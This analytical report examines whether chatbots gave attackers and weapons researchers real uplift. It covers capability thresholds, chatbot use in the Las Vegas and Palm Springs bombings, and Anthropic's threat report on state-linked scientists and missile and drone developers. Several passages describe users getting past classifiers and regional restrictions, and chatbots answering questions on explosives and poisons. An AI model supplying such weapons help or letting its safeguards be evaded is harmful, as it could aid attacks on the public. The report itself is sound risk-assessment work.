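Anthropic has separate thresholds for different users. The ASL-3 threshold concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a weapon. The next threshold, ASL-4, at the time concerned moderately resourced state programs, which a model might help by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it could confidently rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-4 threshold, but not that it had reached ASL-3. The later statement repeats the finding about ASL-4.

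A model could help a beginner and still be of little use to an expert, because a trained virologist already knows much of what it could teach a novice. The tests for the higher threshold required a model to provide things that would be new to an expert as well. In one set of six computational tasks on analyzing and engineering pathogens, all the Claude models tested scored clearly below the rule-out line on four. An expert who spent two days trying to get ideas for new weapons from Opus 4 found it about as capable as its predecessor.

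The 2025 safeguards were consistent with this. Anthropic aimed them mostly at material that might help novices recreate known weapons, and left most other biological research alone. The 2026 statement leaves open whether Opus 4 could have helped a novice recreate one.

### Were the thresholds too low?

Three companies warned of biological risks from their models in 2025, and nobody has since traced a biological attack to one of those companies' models. Every participant in Anthropic's planning trial made critical mistakes even with AI help, and AI gave novices no significant advantage in laboratory work. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the companies' own definitions of dangerous capability.

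But this objection concerns how little evidence the companies required before they acted. The thresholds themselves are demanding. Few people would say a company's threshold was too low if it required safeguards only once a model really did enable novices to create known biological weapons. The companies added safeguards earlier, when they could no longer be confident that the model was below the threshold.

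Acting early makes sense when protection is cheap compared with the possible harm. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* their cost. A company that wants to keep the total expected cost low should add the safeguards when

*p × L > C*

If *L* is 50 times *C*, the safeguards are worth having once *p* exceeds 2%. If *p* is 10%, the company should clearly add them, even though nine times out of ten the model will turn out not to have crossed the threshold. A sensible trigger therefore produces many false alarms, and the company may have been right to protect a model that turns out to be harmless.

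The other reason not to wait for proof is that testing models and building safeguards take time. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* says that public models had overtaken the virologists "many months before our evaluation could confirm it". Hendrycks and Hiscott add that filters can take months to build. A company that starts building them only after someone has shown that a model can seriously help a novice will have had an unprotected model on the market in the meantime. This is why Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

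The same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any alarm, so it needs limits. The burden *C* varies with the safeguards. Anthropic expected its 2025 classifiers to affect only a narrow range of requests, but the safeguards on Fable 5 restrict a wide range of legitimate research and so need a stronger justification. Warnings issued for every new model also don't help anyone identify the dangerous ones. The companies need tests that can rule out danger as well as detect it, and they have to be willing to remove protections when a model passes. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might do this for Opus 4.

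Some critics think the companies require too much evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that some thresholds are so high that a virologist, who has the skill to do harm, could fall below them. Ho and Berg point out that developers have a commercial incentive to test too little, since finding danger brings extra work and restrictions. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could build biological weapons with AI, but that Anthropic had been "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. That judgment seems right for OpenAI and Google DeepMind too.

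The gap between dangerous capability and observed harm is shorter than the announcements of 2025 suggest. For biological weapons, the first model that its developer thought had probably crossed the novice threshold was Mythos Preview, in 2026. Counting the months without observed harm from May 2025 therefore includes a period when the models may not have been capable enough.

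## Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

The 2025 thresholds concern weapons that could kill thousands of people. The violence police have so far linked to chatbots is on a far smaller scale and mostly involves homemade explosives, knives and guns. These cases can't confirm or refute a forecast about epidemics, but they are the best public evidence on whether people who want to do harm use chatbots and whether doing so makes them more effective.

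### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces, had rented the truck and shot himself just before the blast. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Authorities said he acted alone.

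Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT the day before he rented the truck. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that he asked how to buy explosive rifle targets, how much of the material was legal and how to set it off. He also asked about ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona. Several of these questions were more about shopping and the law than about engineering.

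Police released some of Livelsberger's questions but none of ChatGPT's answers, as Information Age noted. OpenAI said its models are designed to refuse harmful instructions, and that in this case ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet". A reporter at the Las Vegas Review-Journal put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT. It answered 21 in depth, all in under eight minutes, and refused one about ammunition. The test suggests the safeguards at the time let most such questions through. It doesn't show what Livelsberger read, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day.

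Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology transitions at Arizona State University, thought Livelsberger could have found everything elsewhere, and said he would worry if a chatbot had supplied hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. The philosopher David Gunkel thought a chatbot differed from a search engine in speed, since its user doesn't have to sort through pages of results. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considered the questions exactly the kind that a model should refuse. Pierson and Maynard can both be right, because a safeguard can fail without making the user more dangerous. Livelsberger had special forces training and had deployed to Afghanistan twice, so he probably needed less help with weapons than most people.

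The county sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the explosion the first incident he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. His claim went further than the published evidence. Livelsberger's questions show that he looked for information, but not that the answers changed what he built.

Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who attacked New Orleans on the same day, January 1, had also prepared explosives, but as far as is known he had no help from AI. According to the US Department of Justice, he had downloaded instructional videos from social media and built devices consistent with them. The devices did not detonate. Two cases can't establish whether attackers learn more from videos or chatbots, but this one shows that step-by-step instructions were easy to get without a chatbot.

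### The Palm Springs bombing

The second bombing did much more damage. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who believed people should not be born without their consent, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four others. An FBI official called the result "probably the largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025).

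The evidence about Bartkus's use of AI comes from an affidavit against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying him with large quantities of a chemical used in homemade explosives. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarizes the affidavit. Chat logs from an AI app indicate that Bartkus looked into producing a large blast with that chemical three days before Park came to stay with him in late January. The two men spent part of the two-week visit "running experiments" in a garage, where the FBI later found chemicals commonly used in homemade bombs.

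*Incident 1104* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, doesn't name the chatbot or its developer, so no company has been held responsible. The entry records that the chatbot responded to the questions, but the Justice Department's account doesn't describe the answers. The database also lists both men as users of the chatbot, whereas the Justice Department attributes the chats to Bartkus alone.

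Bartkus had other sources of help. Law enforcement officials told the Los Angeles Times that he was skilled at assembling explosive devices, and he had built rockets for years. Park allegedly had a recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people long before such chatbots were available. Almost four months passed between the chats and the attack, with experiments in between. The link between the chats and the bomb is also uncertain. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, report that the complaint did not conclusively establish whether the bomb contained the chemical Bartkus had researched.

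Park died in custody that June, less than three weeks after prosecutors announced the charge (Mallin and Sarnoff, 2025, *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*). The allegations against him were therefore never tested at a trial, which might also have made the full conversations public.

In both bombings, investigators have shown that the attacker consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made the bomb possible or more powerful. The AI Incident Database refers to a "but-for" standard of causation, under which AI counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. On the public evidence, both explosions would probably have happened anyway.

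### Knives, rockets and manifestos

In the same month as the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old stabbed three pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A knife attack requires little technical knowledge, so any help from the chatbot was with writing and planning, or perhaps encouragement.

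In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade explosive device onto subway tracks. He claimed to have "used AI" to help make it, according to *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025). David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, discusses this case alongside those in Las Vegas and Pirkkala, and notes that at least two of the three may not count as terrorism. The claim of AI use in the subway case also rests on the suspect's own word, and a suspect may have reasons to shift some of the blame to AI.

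The most technical research appears in a case from India. In November 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed 11 people. India's National Investigation Agency later filed a 7,500-page chargesheet, which Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarizes. One of the accused, described as the "in-house engineer" of an al-Qaeda offshoot, allegedly asked ChatGPT about the materials and construction of explosive rockets, and tested rockets in forests. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) links this research to the explosion, but the chats in the summary concern rockets rather than car bombs. The case is good evidence that a serious group used ChatGPT for weapons research, but much weaker evidence that the research contributed to the deaths.

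In Montreal, police arrested a teenager on August 21, 2026, on suspicion of planning an attack on a school. They allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but have released few details. Adams reports in *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant* that the investigation began with intelligence from the FBI and that the teenager had allegedly posted threats on Telegram.

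The scale of a disaster does not show how much a chatbot contributed to it. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), an article by the broadcaster DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. Neither the pictures nor the legal information would help anyone start a fire.

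### Accounts that OpenAI had already flagged

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

OpenAI's abuse detection identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for the "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had banned the account and discussed a referral internally. MCAC's *RCMP confirm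 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the company contacted them after the shooting.

She got around the ban by opening a second account, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

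Public reports don't establish that Tumbler Ridge was a case of AI-assisted killing, though some people cite it as one. When OpenAI confirmed the ban, it said only that the attacker's use of the chatbot had raised concerns about violence. The reports do establish that a developer can notice a dangerous user months before an attack and still fail to prevent it. The referral looks obvious in hindsight, but to judge the decision fairly, one would need to know how many other accounts raised similar concerns that June and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone.

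In two later cases, OpenAI did alert the authorities. A farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had researched poisons and considered hiring a gunman to kill his eight-year-old son, and police arrested him after OpenAI's warning, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he described a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend, and he was then arrested, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

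A chat log may show a real plan or only a fantasy. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that Brazilian experts question how far such messages can serve as evidence and stress the need to read whole conversations. Arrests like these may therefore not all have prevented attacks.

These referrals also affect the public record, because OpenAI monitors ChatGPT and can notice a plotter who confides in it, but not one who reads a manual at home. Foiled plots may therefore involve chatbots more often than plots in general do. Models that people run on their own computers have the opposite effect, because no developer can see the conversations.

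### Chemical and biological plots

No arrest made public in 2025 or 2026 appears to involve an AI-assisted plot to cause mass casualties with a chemical or biological weapon. The closest cases either had a single intended victim or have no established link to AI.

In 2025, North Carolina police arrested a woman they accuse of using ChatGPT and other online tools to research lethal combinations of prescription drugs to poison her estranged husband, according to NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025). Together with the Brazilian case, this suggests that some people do ask chatbots about poisons. But poisoning a household member is an old crime, and it doesn't require producing and dispersing a chemical agent, the steps that make chemical weapons difficult.

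In another US case, a man threatened to shoot public figures or poison them with a chemical agent. He used ChatGPT to discuss his crimes, the charges he might face and what to expect in federal prison, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A careless tally could count this as a chemical threat involving AI, although his use of the chatbot was closer to seeking legal advice.

Cases that involve a biological toxin don't clearly involve AI. A federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a man over possession of ricin, a poison made from castor beans (Phillips, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, 2026). Neither of the two charges concerns the use of AI. The leader of an extremist group called Maniac Murder Cult himself sent followers instructions for making bombs and ricin, and pleaded guilty to doing so (MCAC, *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting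 Hate Crimes*, 2025).

*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) argues that chatbots could help someone who wants to carry out a toxin attack reach a workable plan faster. It relies on tests in which biosecurity experts drew detailed answers about pathogens from public chatbots. The tests are evidence of what the models will provide, but no would-be attacker took part. The lack of a public arrest makes a large number of chatbot-assisted toxin plots unlikely, but it can't exclude a few. Police or intelligence services could be keeping a plot secret, or prosecutors could have left AI out of a case because they didn't need it to prove a crime.

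### Two counts of AI-assisted plots

Two groups of researchers have collected cases systematically. One is the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, which published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. The paper counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and it analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. It focuses on cases in which AI had a part in operations and leaves out propaganda, by far the better-studied use. It also compares the plots with experts' assessments of how terrorists might misuse AI.

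ICCT judges that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities", but a dozen plots in almost two years are not enough on their own to support that claim. Testing it would also require the total number of plots over the same period and the share in which investigators looked for AI and found none. ICCT selected its cases because AI was present, so they can show how plotters use chatbots but not whether those plotters do better than others.

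Counting only plots in Europe and North America could also make the problem look smaller than it is. ICCT itself cites interviews in which members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described using chatbots heavily, but the count excludes that activity.

Militant Wire, a publication on extremist groups, keeps a database of plots and attacks from 2025 in which the perpetrators used AI for operational planning. Broekaert and Webber (2025) sort these uses into three kinds in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. Perpetrators used AI to learn about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to explosives, to make images of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation with a chatbot that tailored its guidance to them.

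A library or search engine can't easily match the third use, because neither answers follow-up questions about the reader's own situation. Adam Hadley, the director of the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a bomb-making manual is very different from "a bomb-making coach." Such coaching is the best reason to expect real uplift from a chatbot even when every fact it provides is already public.

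Both collections leave out attackers who used AI only for propaganda, and both describe consulting chatbots as a growing practice. Broekaert and Webber call the rise in 2025 "notable" and compare it with extremists' long reliance on forums, social media and messaging apps. That comparison allows a less alarming reading, in which extremists are using chatbots more because everyone is.

### Habit or uplift

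Wells argued in September 2025 that terrorists will switch from search engines to chatbots as other people do, so chatbots will turn up in more investigations and prosecutions. This could happen even if no attacker gains a new ability. None of the public cases at the time appeared to show AI providing a technique that would have been hard to get by other means.

The OECD's *Suspect Used ChatGPT to Plan Disposal of Murder Victims in Florida* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that a man accused of murdering two students had asked ChatGPT about disposing of bodies. Prosecutors used the questions as evidence, much as they might have used a search history a decade earlier.

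A hypothetical example shows why a count of AI-assisted attacks can't establish whether chatbots help attackers succeed. Suppose 100 people a year plan an attack, and 20% of those who don't use a chatbot succeed. The share of plotters who consult chatbots rises from 10% in the first year to 50% in the third. Chatbot users would also succeed 20% of the time if they consulted chatbots only out of habit and got no advantage from them, but 40% of the time if chatbots doubled their chance of success.

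| Illustrative attacks per year | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Habit only: successful attacks involving a chatbot | 2 | 10 |
| Habit only: all successful attacks | 20 | 20 |
| Doubled success: successful attacks involving a chatbot | 4 | 20 |
| Doubled success: all successful attacks | 22 | 30 |

Attacks involving a chatbot increase fivefold in both cases. Only the total number of attacks differs, and that number is noisy. If attacks happened independently at a constant average rate of 22 a year, the total would rise by eight or more between two given years about one time in eight by chance alone. A doubling of success among half of all plotters could therefore go unnoticed for years. The count of attacks involving a chatbot would also rise if police became better at finding chat logs, which they had little reason to look for before 2025.

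Comparing attackers who used a chatbot with attackers who didn't would be more informative. If the chatbot users' devices worked more often, that would suggest uplift, provided the two groups had similar skills, money and accomplices. That condition is hard to meet because chatbot users may be younger and less experienced, which would hide a real benefit, or may prepare more thoroughly in every way, which would make chatbots look helpful even if they weren't. The comparison should also include both devices that failed to detonate, such as Jabbar's, and devices that worked, such as the Palm Springs bomb.

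The timing of any change would also help distinguish habit from uplift. Habitual use should rise with the number of people who use chatbots, while uplift should also rise with the models' capabilities. Habit would be a poor explanation if chatbot use levelled off among plotters but their success kept rising with each generation of models, or if novices began to succeed with weapons that had previously been too difficult for them. A single well-documented case of a beginner who produced a working toxin weapon with a chatbot's help would be stronger evidence of uplift than fifty new cases of people asking about fireworks.

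In a single case, the most useful evidence is the full conversation, together with everything else the attacker read. If an attacker's device failed, forums and videos did not help, and the device worked after the attacker described the failure to a chatbot and followed its advice, that would be strong evidence of uplift. There would be strong evidence that the attacker consulted the chatbot out of habit if it repeated what was already in their browser history, or if they did not use its advice in the device. Investigators would have to publish or at least describe the chatbot's answers, which they did not do for Las Vegas or Palm Springs.

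Researchers who follow extremists disagree about how much a chatbot's convenience matters. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argues that people who lacked time, resources or ability can now get "much further, much faster". Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't expect attacks to become more frequent or more successful overall. Saving a few hours of reading would have made little difference to Bartkus, who spent months on his bomb. Hadley's argument is more plausible for people who would otherwise have given up after an evening of confusing search results, but such people rarely appear in the cases from before chatbots.

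Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organization Moonshot, says a chatbot may also affect users before they research weapons, by validating their grievances and encouraging something they already believe in. This could increase the number of attempts without making attackers more competent, and comparing their devices would not reveal the increase. Klein doesn't claim that the evidence shows AI creating more terrorists. The case files are poor evidence on that question because they cover only people who had already decided to act.

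Wells also compares terrorists with organized criminals. Criminals took up generative AI faster, and its effects on fraud and some kinds of cybercrime are easier to see. Many of the tools are free and simple to use, so cost and difficulty are poor explanations for why terrorists lagged behind. One explanation is that AI helps fraudsters more than bombers, because fraud consists largely of text, images and code that a model can produce, while a bomber still has to obtain materials and build something that works.

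The public cases fit the idea that attackers used chatbots out of habit better than the idea that chatbots made them more capable. Livelsberger asked questions with easily available answers, Bartkus had skill and an accomplice, and the attacker in Pirkkala used a knife. The Red Fort case is the most likely exception, since the accused allegedly asked detailed technical questions and ran repeated tests. If the trial reveals what ChatGPT answered and whether the rockets improved afterwards, it could provide evidence about whether the chatbot helped, which the American bombings did not.

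## Weapons and biological work found in developers' reports

Police usually discover that an attacker used a chatbot only after the attack, but the company that runs the chatbot can sometimes see what a user is doing before anyone gets hurt. Companies publish some of the misuse they find on their own services in threat-intelligence reports, most of which are about hacking, scams and propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) also described five cases of biological research and six involving conventional weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

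### From a blocked request to a published case

In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application to study genetic changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily or evade immunity. A classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, blocked the request. Anthropic's staff then noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute and investigated. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected, and later chose to publish the case.

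Investigators can also get leads from offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they have taken place and which Anthropic lists among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Whatever the lead, a case has to pass through the same stages before the public hears of it:

*published cases = attempts on the service × share detected × share published*

Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these reports, because a reader sees only the number of published cases. If ten groups tried to misuse a model, and the company detected half of them and published every case it detected, it would publish five. It would also publish five if 1,000 groups tried, it detected 5% of them, and it published one in ten of those.

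Comparing one report with the next doesn't solve the problem, because the share of misuse that developers detect also changes. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers to detect work on high-yield explosives and other weapons, so its next report could contain more weapons cases even if fewer people attempt such work. Page counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is either, because Anthropic picked its cases for being notable and new. It devoted 10 pages to biology and 18 to conventional weapons, compared with 107 to hacking, influence campaigns and surveillance.

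Anthropic came closest to a count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could be used for harm as well as good. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not say how many had this potential. The search also covered only work that Anthropic could connect to those institutions. If Anthropic repeated the search every few months with the same method and published the totals, outsiders could at least see whether they were rising or falling.

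### The five biology cases

The users in all five cases were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Who used Claude | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make chikungunya spread more easily or evade immunity | Virologists on a platform for life scientists, with work planned at a military institute | Nothing on the grant application, which a classifier blocked; later, editing of research write-ups |
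| How bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | A researcher at a credible institution | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and antidepressants, though some of the molecules could paralyze | A researcher with state support | Help with a database and with software for designing new molecules |
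| Computer redesign of toxins, mostly for medical purposes | A researcher in a national program | Help with the research and with progress reports that kept the substances vague |

Anthropic explicitly estimated uplift only for the bird flu research. It judged that Claude had provided "primarily clerical assistance" there, because its classifiers had confined the researcher to its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. "Clerical" is an odd word for help with designing studies, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, which suggests that the help was useful. For the cases as a whole, Anthropic reported only that Claude's help ranged from "document curation to true research assistance and acceleration". It concluded that state-linked scientists routinely get around its controls to use Claude in dual-use research, but not that Claude was bringing a biological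 attack closer.

The orthopoxvirus grant application is the best example of what a newer model adds. Claude Opus 5 drafted the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback options in about an hour. This saves a scientist a lot of time, but the application still has to win funding, and someone then has to do the experiments in a high-containment laboratory. The classifier did not block the application because it was explicitly about weakening a virus.

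Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in most of the cases Claude had already done much of what the users asked. The venom and toxin research went ahead "largely unimpeded" by the classifier. Anthropic had aimed the classifier at novices and known weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules. Some coverage gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped all of this work. Volz's New York Times story was headlined *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and Gounder's subtitle refers to five blocked chats.

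Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. It could establish where they were but not what their research was for. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule.

### Weapons research or ordinary science

None of the five is an established case of misuse. Anthropic says it is not asserting that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names partly because naming them could put them in danger. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

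Outside experts read the cases very differently. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before its release, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed to know. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether or how the research was connected to a weapons program. The pathogens all circulate naturally and threaten public health, so there are good reasons to study them, and the US military funds infectious-disease research too. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know what the researcher has published, what the institution is affiliated with, who funds the work and whether the country has an active weapons program.

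Most of the users' secrecy has an innocent explanation, even though it looks incriminating. A scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including proofreading a paper on malaria. Concealing the identity of toxins in a progress report is more suspicious, because nobody needs to do that to get access, but it might not raise the probability of a weapons link much. For illustration, if one such project in a hundred served a weapons program, and weapons researchers were three times as likely as others to keep their substances vague, a vague report would raise the chance that a project serves a weapons program from 1% to about 3%.

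Anthropic replies that scientists may not know what their own work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. That history is a good reason for caution about military institutes. It also means that neither a scientist's evident sincerity nor a medical purpose proves that a project is harmless, so Anthropic could read every message and still not know what the work is for. Koblentz is right that the answer is mostly outside the chat logs.

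### Rockets, drones and military purchasing

The users' purpose is much clearer in the conventional-weapons cases. Three of the users or groups were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and other missile designs. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes that the context clearly points to the Houthis, a militia backed by Iran. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers and stabilizes a missile. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all.

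The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

This is better evidence than the public has from Las Vegas or Palm Springs, because Anthropic could see what its model contributed. It still doesn't establish how much the group gained. The rocket may have failed for reasons unrelated to the software, and Anthropic might not have learned of a later, successful test after it banned the accounts.

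In another case, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. They said Russian state bodies funded them, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. In China, one user had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, then had it play a hostile reviewer to improve each draft. Another Chinese user built software for planning attacks on air defenses and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked that user to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences.

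The last two users were seeking goods and information rather than developing weapons. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find ways to buy European and Chinese goods for Russian government and defense customers, in some cases explicitly to evade European trade controls. A Chinese intelligence writer used it to gather public information about microwave weapons and the companies that supply their parts.

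Anthropic found that the weapons developers already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware. Claude mainly saved them labor. Most of the work is ordinary for arms makers, and a system that intercepts torpedoes is defensive. The work broke Anthropic's rules, and some of it could help kill people in a war, but this danger is different from the epidemics in the forecasts.

### Faster work or new abilities

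Saving labor can amount to giving users a new ability if they had no other way to get the work done. The Chinese torpedo engineers could surely have written their proposal without AI, only more slowly. If the group in Yemen couldn't recruit enough software engineers, Claude may have let it attempt a missile program that it could not otherwise have run. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group could have recruited them. It assesses uplift by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an operation, based on what users did with Claude. Without a comparison group, this method can show that Claude did the work but not what would have happened otherwise.

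OpenAI's threat reports of 2025 and 2026 contain no comparable weapons cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presented ten cases of social engineering, covert influence campaigns and cyber threats. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on hacking, scams, influence campaigns and surveillance proposals. It concluded that hackers had mostly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) again covered scams and influence campaigns, and included one case of "virtual targeting". The October finding concerned the hackers and models of 2025, so it doesn't show how much AI helps a missile engineer in 2026.

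Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series from its security researchers, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as its own Gemini models. The findings Google has put forward are about hacking. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate attacks and carry out more of them. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks. The companies' accounts of hacking have moved from small gains in efficiency towards attackers doing what once took a much larger team. On physical weapons, developers have published little beyond Anthropic's eleven cases, which come from a single report.

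### Experts where the forecasts had novices

The people in Anthropic's report differ from those in the forecasts. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices, and Righetti modeled attackers acting alone. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and 70% thought AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the specialists saw the chief danger in lower barriers for less-skilled people and states. Yet Anthropic's biology cases involve trained scientists, most of them with a known link to a state program or institution, and the weapons developers in its report were skilled in their field.

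One explanation is that experts benefit more from a model because they know what to ask, can recognize a wrong answer and have a laboratory or workshop where they can use a right one. This fits the laboratory trial in which novices gained no significant advantage from AI, and the view of OpenAI's testers that ChatGPT agent would mainly help people with experience.

But the way companies make their reports would produce the same pattern even if novices were trying all the time. Anthropic's classifiers target the kind of help a novice would need to make a known weapon, so many novices would get no further than a refusal. Few analysts would choose an amateur's refused question as a case study, because it is neither notable nor new. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a malicious aim are often not very sophisticated, and it chose to report on users whose purpose was harder to determine.

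In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, which is evidence that amateurs seek such help. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the findings. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and some instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

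Nobody has publicly connected any of the hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons to an attack. Some will have been curious, and some may have been writing fiction. An accurate answer also doesn't necessarily amount to uplift. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that it remains an open question whether chatbots create a new risk here or just make existing information easier to find. The story does show that a company's threat reports can leave out an entire group of users, since OpenAI's case studies didn't mention anyone asking ChatGPT about biological weapons.

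The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the forecasts about novices, but better evidence that a threshold written for novices misses part of the problem. The classifier was not meant to cover the venom and toxin researchers. Anthropic now argues that filters alone can't protect this kind of research because they can't determine a skilled user's intent. The company wants to offer the strongest biology abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

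### Resellers and other blind spots

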